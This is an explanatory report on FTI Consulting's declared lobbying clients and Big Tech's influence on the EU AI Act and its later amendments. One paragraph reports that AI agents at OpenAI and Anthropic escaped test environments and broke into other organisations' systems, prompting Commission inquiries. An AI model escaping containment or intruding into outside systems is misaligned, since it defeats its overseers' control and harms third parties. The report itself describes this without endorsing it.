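# FTI Consulting and Big Tech lobbying on the EU AI Act: what the public record shows

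## What does FTI Consulting do, and what was at stake in the AI Act?

FTI Consulting is an American business advisory firm based in Washington, DC, and listed on the New York Stock Exchange. It mostly restructures troubled companies, supplies expert witnesses and investigates fraud. It also has a public affairs business, whose Brussels office advises companies on dealing with European Union institutions. Some accounts of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, negotiated between 2021 and 2024, count FTI Consulting among the firms that lobbied on it for Big Tech (here Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft).

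### The firm and its Brussels office

FTI Consulting's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, divides the business into five segments. Corporate finance brought in 41% of revenue. Strategic communications, which includes public affairs, brought in 10% and employed 907 of the firm's 6,421 fee-earning staff. The firm reports total 2025 revenue of $3.80 billion in its profile in Best in Brussels (2026), a directory of consultancies, so strategic communications earned roughly $380 million worldwide. Public affairs is one of three lines in that segment, alongside corporate reputation and financial communications, and includes government relations, public policy advocacy and opinion polling. A separate segment, economic consulting, sells analyses for court cases, regulatory proceedings and public policy debates, so a company could buy an economic study from one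 part of the firm and lobbying advice from another.

The firm also counts 95 of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, as clients. It is therefore very likely that at least one Big Tech company has paid FTI Consulting for something, but the work could have been on a merger or a patent dispute. A client relationship somewhere in the world is weak evidence of lobbying in Brussels.

FTI Consulting has been in Brussels since 2003. During the AI Act negotiations, it advertised "100+" consultants there in Best in Brussels (2022) and "130+" in Best in Brussels (2023). The figure in the 2026 edition is again "100+". These are round numbers meant for potential clients, and the accounts of its Belgian company are firmer. According to *Fti Consulting Belgium*, a page on the business-data service Companyweb, staff rose from 71 in 2020 to 109 in 2023, and turnover from €21.0 million to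 €34.4 million. The 109 are full-time equivalents, which may explain part of the gap with the advertised "130+".

The office's staff grew by about half, and its turnover by more, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. The timing is weak evidence that the Act drove this growth, because the company-wide figures do not separate digital services and technology hardware from the other seven specialisms in the 2023 profile, which include banking, chemicals, healthcare and energy.

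### What a lobbying consultancy sells

Companies pay lobbying consultancies to follow lawmaking, plan their approach to officials, arrange meetings or speak for them. FTI Consulting's directory profiles group its services under the headings "intelligence", "build", "advocate" and "communicate". The firm promises to be a client's "ears and eyes on the ground in Brussels" under "intelligence", and to prepare clients to "engage the right people at the right time with the right message" under "advocate".

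In practice the trade covers six kinds of work, which differ a good deal in what an outsider can see of them.

| Service | What the consultancy does | Name an outsider is likely to see |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Follows drafts, committee sessions and political gossip, and reports to the client | None |
| Strategy | Picks the officials worth approaching and the arguments to use | The client, once it acts on the advice |
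| Drafting | Writes position papers and proposed amendments | The client |
| Arranging meetings | Contacts the official's staff and briefs the client's | Usually the client |
| Speaking for the client | Attends meetings in the client's place or at its side | The consultancy, sometimes with the client |
| Running a coalition | Provides the staff of an association or campaign | The coalition |

When a consultancy handles monitoring, strategy, drafting or arranging meetings, its client can be the only visible lobbyist. *Byte by byte*, a November 2023 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes a 134-page document that Meta sent to EU governments in 2023. The document set out Meta's preferred wording for dozens of articles beside the three institutions' versions. Meta's own staff may well have written all of it, but the officials who received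 it had no way to tell whether a consultancy had helped, and readers today don't either.

When large companies fund a coalition that speaks for a group such as start-ups, a meeting record may show only the coalition's name, leaving out both the companies and the consultancy involved. An anonymous participant in the technical bodies that write standards to accompany the Act told Corporate Europe Observatory that consultants may join without disclosing whom they work for.

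Lobbying registers fill some of these gaps because consultancies declare their clients there. But a declaration alone doesn't establish that a consultancy held a particular meeting or worked on a particular amendment for that client.

### From proposal to law

The targets of lobbying on the Act changed as the text moved through the EU's institutions. The European Commission drafts EU laws, so its officials were the people to persuade until it published its proposal in April 2021. The draft then went to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which worked on it in parallel.

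One place to lobby was the Council, where member states' governments agree a common position. Lobbyists could approach ministries in every capital and the diplomats those ministries send to Brussels. The Council settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The other was the European Parliament, which did not vote on its position until June 2023. The obvious targets for lobbyists there were the two members in charge of the file, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, followed by the members who spoke for other political groups and anyone else who might table an amendment. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI registered by members from January to mid-October 2023, of which 225 took place before the June vote.

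Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated the final text in closed meetings called trilogues, reaching a political deal in December 2023. Few people take part in trilogues, which makes access to each participant more valuable. Google and Microsoft sent position papers to national governments during this phase, and lobbyists also sought out the Commission, whose official role in a trilogue is to mediate.

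The Parliament held its formal vote on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to Springlex (2024), an online copy of the Act. By then lobbyists could change little in the text itself, and could turn to the standards and guidance that would determine what it meant in practice.

### Who should answer for a general-purpose model?

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI by use. It would have banned a few uses, placed strict rules on "high-risk" ones such as hiring or policing, and left most of the rest alone. This approach works tolerably for software with one purpose, but badly for general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT, because it can be put to many uses. Lawmakers therefore had to decide whether duties should fall on the company that builds the model or the company that puts it to a risky use.

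A bank that wants to automate decisions on consumer loans might rent a language model from an AI company, connect it to applicants' records and use it to score each application. The system might then give lower scores to people from certain neighbourhoods because of a pattern the model learned in training.

If the law regulates only how a model is used, the bank has to find and fix the fault. The argument for this is that the bank chose to use the model for lending, knows its customers, and can have a loan officer check the refusals. But it did not choose the training data, probably cannot see them, and may have little power to demand answers if it rents the model from a very large supplier. If the law regulates the model itself, the AI company has to look for such faults before it sells the model. The company has the data and engineers to do so, but it may not know that a bank is scoring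 loans with its product, and the same checks would add to the cost of a model that another customer uses to tidy up meeting notes.

The large model builders preferred rules on how AI is used rather than on the models themselves. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had made the same argument before it released ChatGPT. Corporate Europe Observatory regards this as an attempt to push the regulatory burden onto customers, and the companies had a clear commercial interest in the argument. But it had other supporters. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the Parliament, objected that an early plan to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". About 150 European companies signed an open letter warning of disproportionate costs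 and liability.

The institutions' positions moved several times:

- The Council's text of December 2022 would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but it left the hard questions for the Commission to answer later.
- In March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache proposed to treat systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk.
- The Parliament's position of June 2023 dropped that idea in favour of separate duties for "foundation models", models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Their makers would have to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.
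- By October 2023 the negotiators were discussing a top tier of very capable models, with outside audits.

Then France, Germany and Italy reportedly resisted any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. France had a national interest in Mistral AI, a young French company that builds such models. The outcome may not be due to Big Tech's lobbying alone, because some governments had their own reasons to want the same thing.

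### What the Act requires, and where it stands in 2026

The final Act divides the duties. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a law journal article, explains the division largely by control: each company answers for the part of the chain that it can actually influence. Under the current text, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of a general-purpose model must do four things:

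- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries "systemic risk". That label is for the most powerful models, and training with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations triggers it. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control.

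The result was mixed for the model builders. Google and Microsoft had asked negotiators to delete the requirement to disclose copyrighted training material, but the adopted Act requires a public summary of training content. However, it limits the duty to assess and reduce model-level risks to the systemic-risk tier, whereas the Parliament had wanted every maker of a foundation model to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights.

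In the bank's case, the AI company must give it documentation. The bank has most of the other duties because it both builds the scoring system and uses it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among the high-risk uses. As the builder, the bank must manage risks, document the system and put it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. As the user, it must provide human oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system, according to a legal commentary on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

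These two sets of duties now apply from different dates. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including those for the bank, to 2 December 2027, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It left model providers' duties on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. So in December 2026 the AI company already has to supply its documentation, while the bank has another year before its high-risk duties begin. Microsoft and OpenAI argued for nearly the opposite while the EU was negotiating the Act.

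Enforcement against model providers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, examine models and order corrections, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office also opened a channel for companies like the bank to report model providers that break the rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

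In October the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after AI agents at both companies had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of 6 December the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research and both happened during testing.

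## What did the watchdog reports find, and do they name FTI Consulting?

Corporate Europe Observatory published two long reports in 2023 on lobbying over the AI Act, and neither names FTI Consulting in its text. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), published in February, covers the dispute until just before the trilogues, and *Byte by byte*, published in November, continues into them. The group's December 2023 statement on the Act, its April 2025 report on the rules for model providers and its January 2026 analysis of the Digital Omnibus don't name the firm either.

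The group did name FTI Consulting once, in an earlier study of other laws. Bank, Duffy and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The Lobby Network* that Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and the chipmaker Qualcomm had hired the most lobbying consultancies in 2019 and 2020, and gave FTI Consulting as one of three examples. They did not say which of the six had hired it. Their case study was the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two laws on online platforms. The Commission had not yet proposed the AI Act in the years they covered. The watchdogs never wrote that FTI Consulting lobbied on the AI Act for all of Big Tech, though a reader could easily conclude this from combining the 2021 list with the 2023 reports.

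The firm did work on the Act, though. LobbyFacts, a database that republishes the EU Transparency Register, has an April 2024 copy of FTI Consulting's declaration, in which the firm lists the AI Act among the laws it targets and Meta as a client for that law among others. So its absence from the reports doesn't show that it stayed out of the debate, and probably has more to do with how the watchdogs counted.

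### How the watchdogs counted meetings

Schyns used documents from freedom-of-information requests to the Commission and to Sweden's mission to the EU, interviews with about a dozen insiders and experts, and the European Parliament's meeting records. Parltrack, a project that collects Parliament data, scraped those records on 16 January 2023 and found 35,287 declared lobby meetings. Schyns kept the 1,012 meetings whose descriptions mentioned AI or the Parliament's special committee on AI. Those meetings were with 551 different lobbyists.

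For the second report, Corporate Europe Observatory repeated the exercise with records scraped on 12 October 2023 and added the meetings that commissioners and other senior Commission officials had reported.

| Who held the meetings on AI | Period | Total | With industry and trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Parliament | 2019 to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 (56%) |
| Members of the Parliament | January to mid-October 2023 | 277 | 185 (67%) |
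| Senior Commission officials | 2023, up to the report | 97 | 84 (87%) |

Civil society had 13% of the Parliament meetings in the first period and about 10% in the second. It had 12 of the 97 Commission meetings, while Google alone had 10.

"Industry" here includes much more than Big Tech. Google topped the first ranking with 28 meetings in the Parliament, but a consumer organisation, BEUC, came second with 18. Microsoft had 14, the engineering company Siemens 12 and Meta 10. Apple and Amazon did not make the top ten, so they had no more than nine each. The five Big Tech companies therefore account for at most about 7% of the declared meetings under their own names. To show that they dominated the debate, one would need evidence about the associations they belong to and about what happened outside the meetings that MEPs chose to declare.

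A lot of lobbying took place outside the reported meetings. Only the MEPs in charge of a law and those following it for each political group had to report their meetings, and some did so only after Schyns contacted them. The far-right Identity and Democracy group had reported no meetings on AI, which Schyns found hard to believe. Assistants did not have to report anything, and one told Schyns that good lobbyists prefer to meet assistants because assistants do the drafting. There was no comparable data for the Council.

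A bigger problem for anyone looking for FTI Consulting is that none of the categories is for consultancies. Schyns sorted lobbyists into industry, trade associations, public bodies, academia (with think tanks) and civil society, and left 36 meetings unlabelled. A consultancy that met a member for a client would probably be counted as industry or left unlabelled, and the totals would not show who the client was. The published ranking lists only ten lobbyists, none of them a consultancy. The other 541 appear only in the data behind the report, so the ranking does not show whether FTI Consulting is among them.

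On 2 February 2023 FTI Consulting met Werner Stengg, an adviser to the Commission's executive vice-president Margrethe Vestager, to discuss the AI Act, according to LobbyFacts. The second report counts meetings of this type held in 2023. It assigns all 97 of its Commission meetings to three groups: 84 with industry and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academia. If the FTI meeting is included, it is presumably one of the 84, and the client could be a technology company, an insurer or anyone else.

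In their 2021 study, Bank and colleagues handled this better by giving consultancies their own category. They found that consultancies had six of the 271 Commission meetings on the two platform laws, or about 2%, and added that most consultancies lobby for industry anyway. A separate category in 2023 might have been just as small.

### What Google, Microsoft and Meta asked for

The position papers are the strongest part of both reports because they are companies' own statements, under their own names, of what they wanted.

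The first round concerned the Council's treatment of general-purpose AI. Minutes that Schyns obtained show that the Commission initially saw no need even to define such systems. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, proposed requirements for them, and the governments split over the proposal. Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to the companies that provide the models. It added in a July 2022 paper that several of the Act's requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for such systems. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, the next chair, that the Act needed no specific section on general-purpose AI. The US government sent the Czech government a paper with much the same objection.

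The second round of lobbying came during the 2023 trilogues, over the Parliament's proposed duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory got these papers through requests to the Swedish government. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts checking the models and to exempt models that are not on the market. It also wanted the duty to tell people about AI content to cover only "image, audio and video", while Google wanted it to cover only "deep fakes". Either limit would have left out text from chatbots. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed disclosing copyrighted training material and resisted reporting on environmental impact, although Microsoft was willing to discuss energy efficiency.

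Meta's 134-page document copied the layout of the negotiators' working paper. Meta replaced the column for the draft agreement with one headed "Meta's suggestion" and gave reasons for each change. It presumably chose this format so that officials could paste from the document directly.

The companies did not always agree. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, Microsoft argued that the Act should regulate only the most capable foundation models. Four days later, it became public that the negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the timing as a sign that Microsoft had inside knowledge. A few days later, Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier. The adopted Act has a tier for the most powerful models, despite Google's objection. It also places lighter duties on the makers of less capable models, so Microsoft got only part of what it wanted.

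The watchdogs give no indication that a consultancy drafted any of these papers.

### Groups that spoke for start-ups and small companies

The reports do document one indirect channel, which is lobbying through third-party groups that speak for others but get some or all of their funding from large companies. In September 2022 BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association that Microsoft founded in 1988, circulated a letter urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who runs the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that Big Tech had asked some small companies in his network to sign it. His organisation advised them not to. He reasoned that if the Act spared the companies that build the models, the small companies that use them would have to do the work of complying.

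Allied for Startups, an international network of start-up associations, signed anyway. Its sponsors include all five Big Tech companies. It told Schyns that it forms its positions with its member associations, and that the proposed duties would also apply to many European start-ups. It also says that sponsors have no vote. BSA argued that the duties would be disproportionate for developers "large and small", and that users would lose access to useful tools.

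These replies have some basis. A start-up that rents a model benefits when the model's builder has to test and document it, while a start-up that trains its own models has to do that work itself. Start-ups therefore had different interests, and a group could oppose the duties in good faith. However, a lawmaker who read the letter could not tell from the signature that Google and Microsoft were helping to fund the network.

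SME Connect, another network for small companies with Big Tech firms among its "friends", drew similar suspicion. Axel Voss, who followed the AI Act for the Parliament's conservatives, defended it as a forum that hosts discussions, takes no position of its own and sends members no written input. Three social democratic members, Christel Schaldemose, René Repasi and Paul Tang, had complained to the Parliament's president about both networks, citing "covert misleading ways" of influencing lawmakers. Their complaint concerned the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act. Schyns found no public follow-up by early 2023.

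A later complaint was more successful. LobbyControl (2025), a German watchdog that often works with Corporate Europe Observatory, reported that the EU Transparency Register had made Allied for Startups correct its entry after understating its lobbying budget for years. This supports the watchdogs' doubts about the network's openness, but it doesn't establish who decided the network's position on the AI Act.

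The watchdogs do not connect FTI Consulting with the BSA letter or either network, so any claim that the firm was involved in them would be a guess.

### Did the lobbying weaken the Act?

In December 2023, France, Germany and Italy were still resisting binding rules for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) called their stance "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". As evidence, it cited tours of Europe by the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the fact that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with industry. But the Commission's meetings are poor evidence of why three national governments took a position.

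France fits this explanation least well. Its officials proposed duties for general-purpose AI in 2022, but its government called the proposed obligations too stringent in late 2023. Mistral AI had launched in May of that year and raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had advised the company from its founding, argued that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Germany had its own model builder, Aleph Alpha, which had just raised $500 million, and its economy minister, Robert Habeck, said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home. Both governments had a clear industrial motive for wanting lighter obligations.

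The watchdog argues that these start-ups were not so separate from Big Tech. Mistral's founders had worked for Meta and Google, and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt was a major investor. The founder of Aleph Alpha had sold a company to Apple and worked there. The start-ups and Big Tech were connected, and their interests did overlap on this law. But a company that hopes to compete with Google has its own reasons to want light rules. On the evidence in the watchdog's own reports, Mistral did at least as much as Big Tech to shape the French position.

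Whether the Act was weakened also depends on which earlier text it is compared with. The final Act is weaker than the Parliament's position but much stricter on model builders than the Commission's April 2021 proposal, which had no duties for general-purpose models. In February 2023, Schyns thought strict obligations for general-purpose AI were "highly unlikely" to come out of the trilogues, and the Act's duties on model providers arguably go further than that forecast. The watchdogs reply that the deal left much of the detail to a voluntary code, which companies could then lobby to soften.

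The classification of high-risk systems is the better example of weakening. Under the original proposal, any AI system in a listed area such as hiring or education counted as high-risk. The Parliament then let companies opt out by notifying the authorities that their system posed no significant harm. During the trilogues, the Commission suggested a filter with three conditions, which companies would apply to their own products. The Parliament's legal service objected that this left companies "wide room" to decide for themselves, and more than a hundred civil society organisations called for the filter's removal. Corporate Europe Observatory recounts that the negotiators agreed to the filter in principle in late October 2023. The result is weaker than the original proposal and close to what companies wanted. Those companies included Uber, Spotify and Snap as well as Microsoft, so this looks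 like a success for industry in general.

The meeting counts can't show how much of this was persuasion. Lobbying in the Parliament peaked in March 2023, with 67 declared meetings, and in the following months members dropped the idea of treating all such systems as high-risk. This fits the watchdog's account, but it also fits one in which lobbyists were reacting to a proposal that was already unpopular. Members seem to have met mostly people they already agreed with. In Schyns's data, conservative and liberal members held 61% of the industry meetings and 23% of those with civil society, while the Greens and the Left held nearly half of the civil society meetings.

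The companies' lobbying probably influenced the AI Act's rules on self-assessment, but the evidence that it influenced the rules on foundation models is much weaker.

### The code of practice and the Digital Omnibus

Once the Act was law, lobbying shifted to the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which details how model providers can meet their duties. The code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains.

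The Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the code from September 2024 and approved nearly 400 organisations to take part. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl from April 2025, describes two classes of participant. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. About 350 other organisations submitted questions through an app and could not unmute themselves in meetings. Google complained to the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed" by everyone else, which was true of their numbers but not of their access.

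This report has better evidence of influence than the two from 2023. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" be moved from the list of risks that providers must check to the optional list. The third draft made that change. It also weakened a duty to check the copyright status of outside datasets, requiring only "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. A specific request followed by a matching change is more persuasive than a count of meetings, although the drafters may have had other reasons too.

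The consultancies in this report worked for the Commission, which had hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the think tank CEPS to help it run the process. Microsoft had given Wavestone a partner award in 2024. Accenture, which works closely with several model providers, owned Intellera, and CEPS's corporate members included all of Big Tech. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The two watchdogs thought the ties were a conflict of interest and took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. FTI Consulting was not one of the three contractors, and none of them was involved as a lobbyist for a technology company.

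In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the Act itself as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the proposal's wording with requests from companies and trade associations. The trade associations CCIA and DigitalEurope had asked for a delay of at least twelve months after the relevant standards or guidance became available, and Meta had asked for a pause. The Commission proposed postponing part of the Act by almost a year and a half. DigitalEurope and DOT Europe, another trade association, also wanted to end the public registration of systems that companies had judged not to be high-risk. The Commission proposed deleting this registration requirement, which was the safeguard attached to the self-assessment filter of 2023.

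The comparison names no consultancy. As is usual with this method, similar wording shows that a company got what it wanted but doesn't prove that the company caused the result. The two groups concede this in one case, where they concluded that insurers had more influence than Big Tech on how EU data protection law treats automated decisions. The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer such allegations, invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond to the analysis, and none did.

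## Which technology clients has FTI Consulting declared, and for what work?

FTI Consulting has declared two Big Tech clients for work on the AI Act in Brussels, Amazon and Meta. It also worked for Google in 2023, but on other laws, and its client list for that year doesn't include Microsoft, Apple or OpenAI. In Germany, the firm declared an assignment from the chipmaker NVIDIA on how the country would carry out the Act.

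### The Brussels clients in 2023

The most useful year to check is 2023, when the Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act and the trilogues took place. FTI's declaration for that year, as republished by LobbyFacts, lists 89 clients, each with a fee range and a description of the laws involved. At least 14 of the descriptions mention the AI Act, and there may be a few more, because some of the longer descriptions are cut off mid-sentence.

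These are the best-known technology companies on the list:

| Client | Fee for all work in 2023 | AI Act listed? | Other subjects listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | €400,000–499,999 | Yes | Product safety, data transfers to the US, platform work, liability for AI |
| TikTok | €400,000–499,999 | Yes | Digital Services Act, Digital Markets Act, data protection |
| Google | €200,000–299,999 | No | Renewable energy, energy efficiency, repair of goods, disinformation, hate speech |
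| Waymo | €100,000–199,999 | Yes | Liability, data access, machinery, vehicle approval |
| ASML | €100,000–199,999 | No | Trade, European Chips Act |
| Meta | €25,000–49,999 | Yes | Digital Services Act, detection of child sexual abuse material |
| Uber | €10,000–24,999 | No | Sustainability |

Google, Amazon and Meta were FTI clients in 2023. All three were among the six companies that *The Lobby Network* had named in 2021 as the biggest users of lobbying consultancies. Amazon was probably already a client around 2016. AALEP's *About FTI Consulting*, an undated page from an association of Brussels lobbyists, includes it in a list of FTI's accounts. The list probably dates from around 2016 because it also includes a group of creditors of Heta, an Austrian "bad bank" whose debt dispute was largely settled that year.

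FTI's work for Waymo probably shouldn't be counted as lobbying for Google on general-purpose AI, although both companies belong to Alphabet. Waymo makes self-driving cars, and the other laws in its description concern vehicles, machinery and liability for accidents. The company was most likely interested in how the AI Act would treat a car's driving system.

### How much work did the fees buy?

Each fee covers all of FTI's declared work for the client, so it is an upper limit on what the client paid FTI for work on the AI Act. Amazon's fee covers five subjects and Meta's covers three. Together the two companies paid FTI between €425,000 and €550,000 in 2023, an unknown part of which was for the AI Act.

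The Belgian company's turnover in 2023 was about €316,000 per full-time employee. At that rate, Meta's fee paid for roughly one to two months of one person's work, spread over three laws. That could have covered some monitoring, a few introductions or help with a document, but it was far too little to run Meta's campaign on the AI Act. Amazon's fee paid for about a year and a half of one person's time, enough for steady work on several laws at once.

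Big Tech was also a modest part of FTI's lobbying business. LobbyFacts puts the office's total fees for 2023 at €8.18 million. This is a minimum, the sum of the bottom of every client's range, with the five smallest clients counted at €10,000 each. The tops of the ranges add up to about €13.5 million. Amazon, Google and Meta together accounted for between 5% and 10% of the fees. FTI's largest client was Mastercard, at €700,000 to €799,999. The chemical company Chemours and the fertiliser maker Yara were in the same range as Amazon.

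### The other clients interested in the AI Act

Most of the clients FTI declared for the AI Act were not large technology companies. They included Zurich Insurance, General Motors, the American health insurer UnitedHealth, the retail association EuroCommerce, the media company Paramount and several financial technology groups. Zurich and General Motors each paid €200,000 to €299,999, several times Meta's fee, but the work described for them also covers many more laws.

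Some of these clients had reasons to want different things from the Act. Like the bank that scores loan applications, an insurer or retailer that rents a language model benefits from strict duties on the model's builder. Meta opposed disclosing copyrighted training material, while Paramount owns a large catalogue of films and television programmes that AI companies might want to train on. FTI's declaration doesn't include the positions it argued for, so there is no way to tell whether its work for one client ever conflicted with its work for another. But an office with this client list is hard to describe as a lobbying arm of Big Tech on the AI Act.

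The client mix also makes FTI's meetings hard to interpret. Werner Stengg, an adviser to Commissioner Vestager, met FTI on 7 November 2022 to discuss "AI and the data economy" and again in February 2023 to discuss the AI Act. The subject lines would fit Amazon, but also Zurich or General Motors. These were the only two meetings about AI among the 22 that LobbyFacts lists for FTI between the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and the political deal in December 2023. The rest were mostly about finance, with some on health, energy and other subjects.

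The list has no meetings between 18 April 2023 and 11 April 2024, a period that includes all of the trilogues. But it covers only commissioners, their advisers and directors-general. In those months, FTI could have met lower-ranking officials, members of the Parliament or national diplomats, or prepared clients for meetings they attended alone.

By April 2024, FTI's list of current clients still included Amazon, Google, TikTok and Waymo, but Meta was gone and NVIDIA had joined. FTI did not have to declare fees or the laws involved for the current year, so the list doesn't show what NVIDIA wanted in Brussels. NVIDIA's absence from the 2023 list suggests that it hired the Brussels office only after negotiators had reached their deal on the Act.

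### NVIDIA's mandate in Germany

Germany's lobbying register has more detail on NVIDIA. The Lobbyregister's *FTI Consulting SC GmbH* (2025), the entry for FTI's German company as of 24 November 2025, reports that NVIDIA GmbH paid between €100,001 and €150,000 for 2024. FTI assigned three people to arrange meetings with political officials in the federal government and members of the Bundestag about the regulatory conditions for developing and using AI in Germany.

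This was an ordinary fee for the German office. Ten of its 19 clients were in the same bracket, including Bank of America and the packaging company Tetra Pak. The whole office reported lobbying work equal to 1.23 full-time jobs in 2024, although it named 21 people who do it. FTI says in the entry that in most cases its clients do the lobbying themselves, in the legal sense. For NVIDIA, that would mean FTI arranged meetings at which NVIDIA's own staff did the lobbying.

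FTI linked the NVIDIA mandate to four policy items:

- "EU AI Act", which FTI describes only as the German implementation of the regulation;
- the EU's energy efficiency directive, as it applies to data centres;
- a planned German strategy for training skilled workers for the chip industry;
- the further development of Germany's national AI strategy.

The energy item contains the clearest request of the four, and a German official reading it would understand what NVIDIA wanted. Regulators often judge a data centre by its power usage effectiveness, which is the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. A site with efficient cooling can score well even if its chips are slow and waste power. FTI's text calls for broader criteria that also account for the computing work a data centre does. Such criteria would suit NVIDIA, which sells fast chips.

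By contrast, the AI Act item contains no request, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA wanted lighter supervision, a particular regulator, quicker guidance or something else. There was also less left to influence, because the Act applies directly in every member state and Germany mainly had to decide which authorities would enforce it and how. The Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, so meetings in Berlin about German implementation could do little to change the duties that Google, Microsoft and Meta had fought over in 2023.

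### When did the German work start and end?

FTI declared the AI Act item on 28 June 2024, five weeks after the Council's final vote on the Act, according to the Lobbyregister's page on the item, *EU AI Act* (2026). The date is probably when someone filled in the form rather than when FTI began working on the Act for NVIDIA.

FTI almost certainly entered its existing work in the register all at once, most likely to meet a disclosure requirement. The register numbers policy items in sequence, and 13 of FTI's 19 items fall within a run of 14 numbers. They cover hydrogen, solar power, packaging, consumer credit and medical cannabis as well as AI. FTI's previous Lobbyregister entry stopped being current at 21:57 on Friday 28 June, and a consultancy doesn't take on work in that many unrelated fields in one evening. The NVIDIA work could therefore have started earlier in 2024, which would fit with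 NVIDIA already being a client of the Brussels office by April.

FTI removed the NVIDIA mandate from its Lobbyregister entry between 15 and 19 December 2025. The November 2025 version, which lists the mandate, was current until 15 December, and the 19 December version omits it. The simplest explanation is that the contract had ended or was about to.

The AI Act item was still on the list on 29 June 2026, with no client shown on its page. FTI doesn't seem to remove items when a mandate ends, which could explain the missing client without there being a hidden one. In the December version, 11 of its 19 policy items had no client attached, including a package of solar laws that Germany had passed in 2024. The AI Act item is therefore very weak evidence that FTI was still working on the Act in Germany in 2026.

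### Amazon Web Services, ASML and a treaty on weapons

FTI's German office has other technology clients, but it did not link their mandates to the AI Act. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, paid between €100,001 and €150,000 for 2024, the same bracket as NVIDIA. FTI analysed energy regulation and identified the people Amazon should approach. The mandate covers electricity grids and renewable energy, and FTI declared that it relates to no specific law. It was still in the register on 19 December 2025, when NVIDIA's was no longer listed.

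The work has some connection to AI because data centres use a great deal of electricity, but having Amazon as the client does not make it lobbying on the AI Act. The evidence that Amazon used FTI for the AI Act comes from Brussels, where FTI named the law.

ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for producing advanced chips, paid FTI's German office between €50,001 and €100,000 for 2024. FTI followed export controls and foreign policy for ASML and arranged meetings with officials and members of the Bundestag. This work also relates to AI only indirectly, through the supply of chips.

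One AI-related item in the German entry is a call for Germany to start negotiations on a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons operating outside meaningful human control and set limits on all others. FTI did not link a client to it in either the November or the December 2025 version. A campaign group is a plausible client, though this is a guess. Disarmament campaigners have wanted something similar for years, and FTI works for campaign groups in Germany, including a non-profit coalition that wants nitrites out of processed meat.

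## How much of a consultancy's lobbying can be traced?

Public records can usually show that a registered consultancy worked for a client on a particular EU law. They seldom show what the consultancy did, and almost never which part of the law the client wanted to change.

### What consultancies must declare in Brussels

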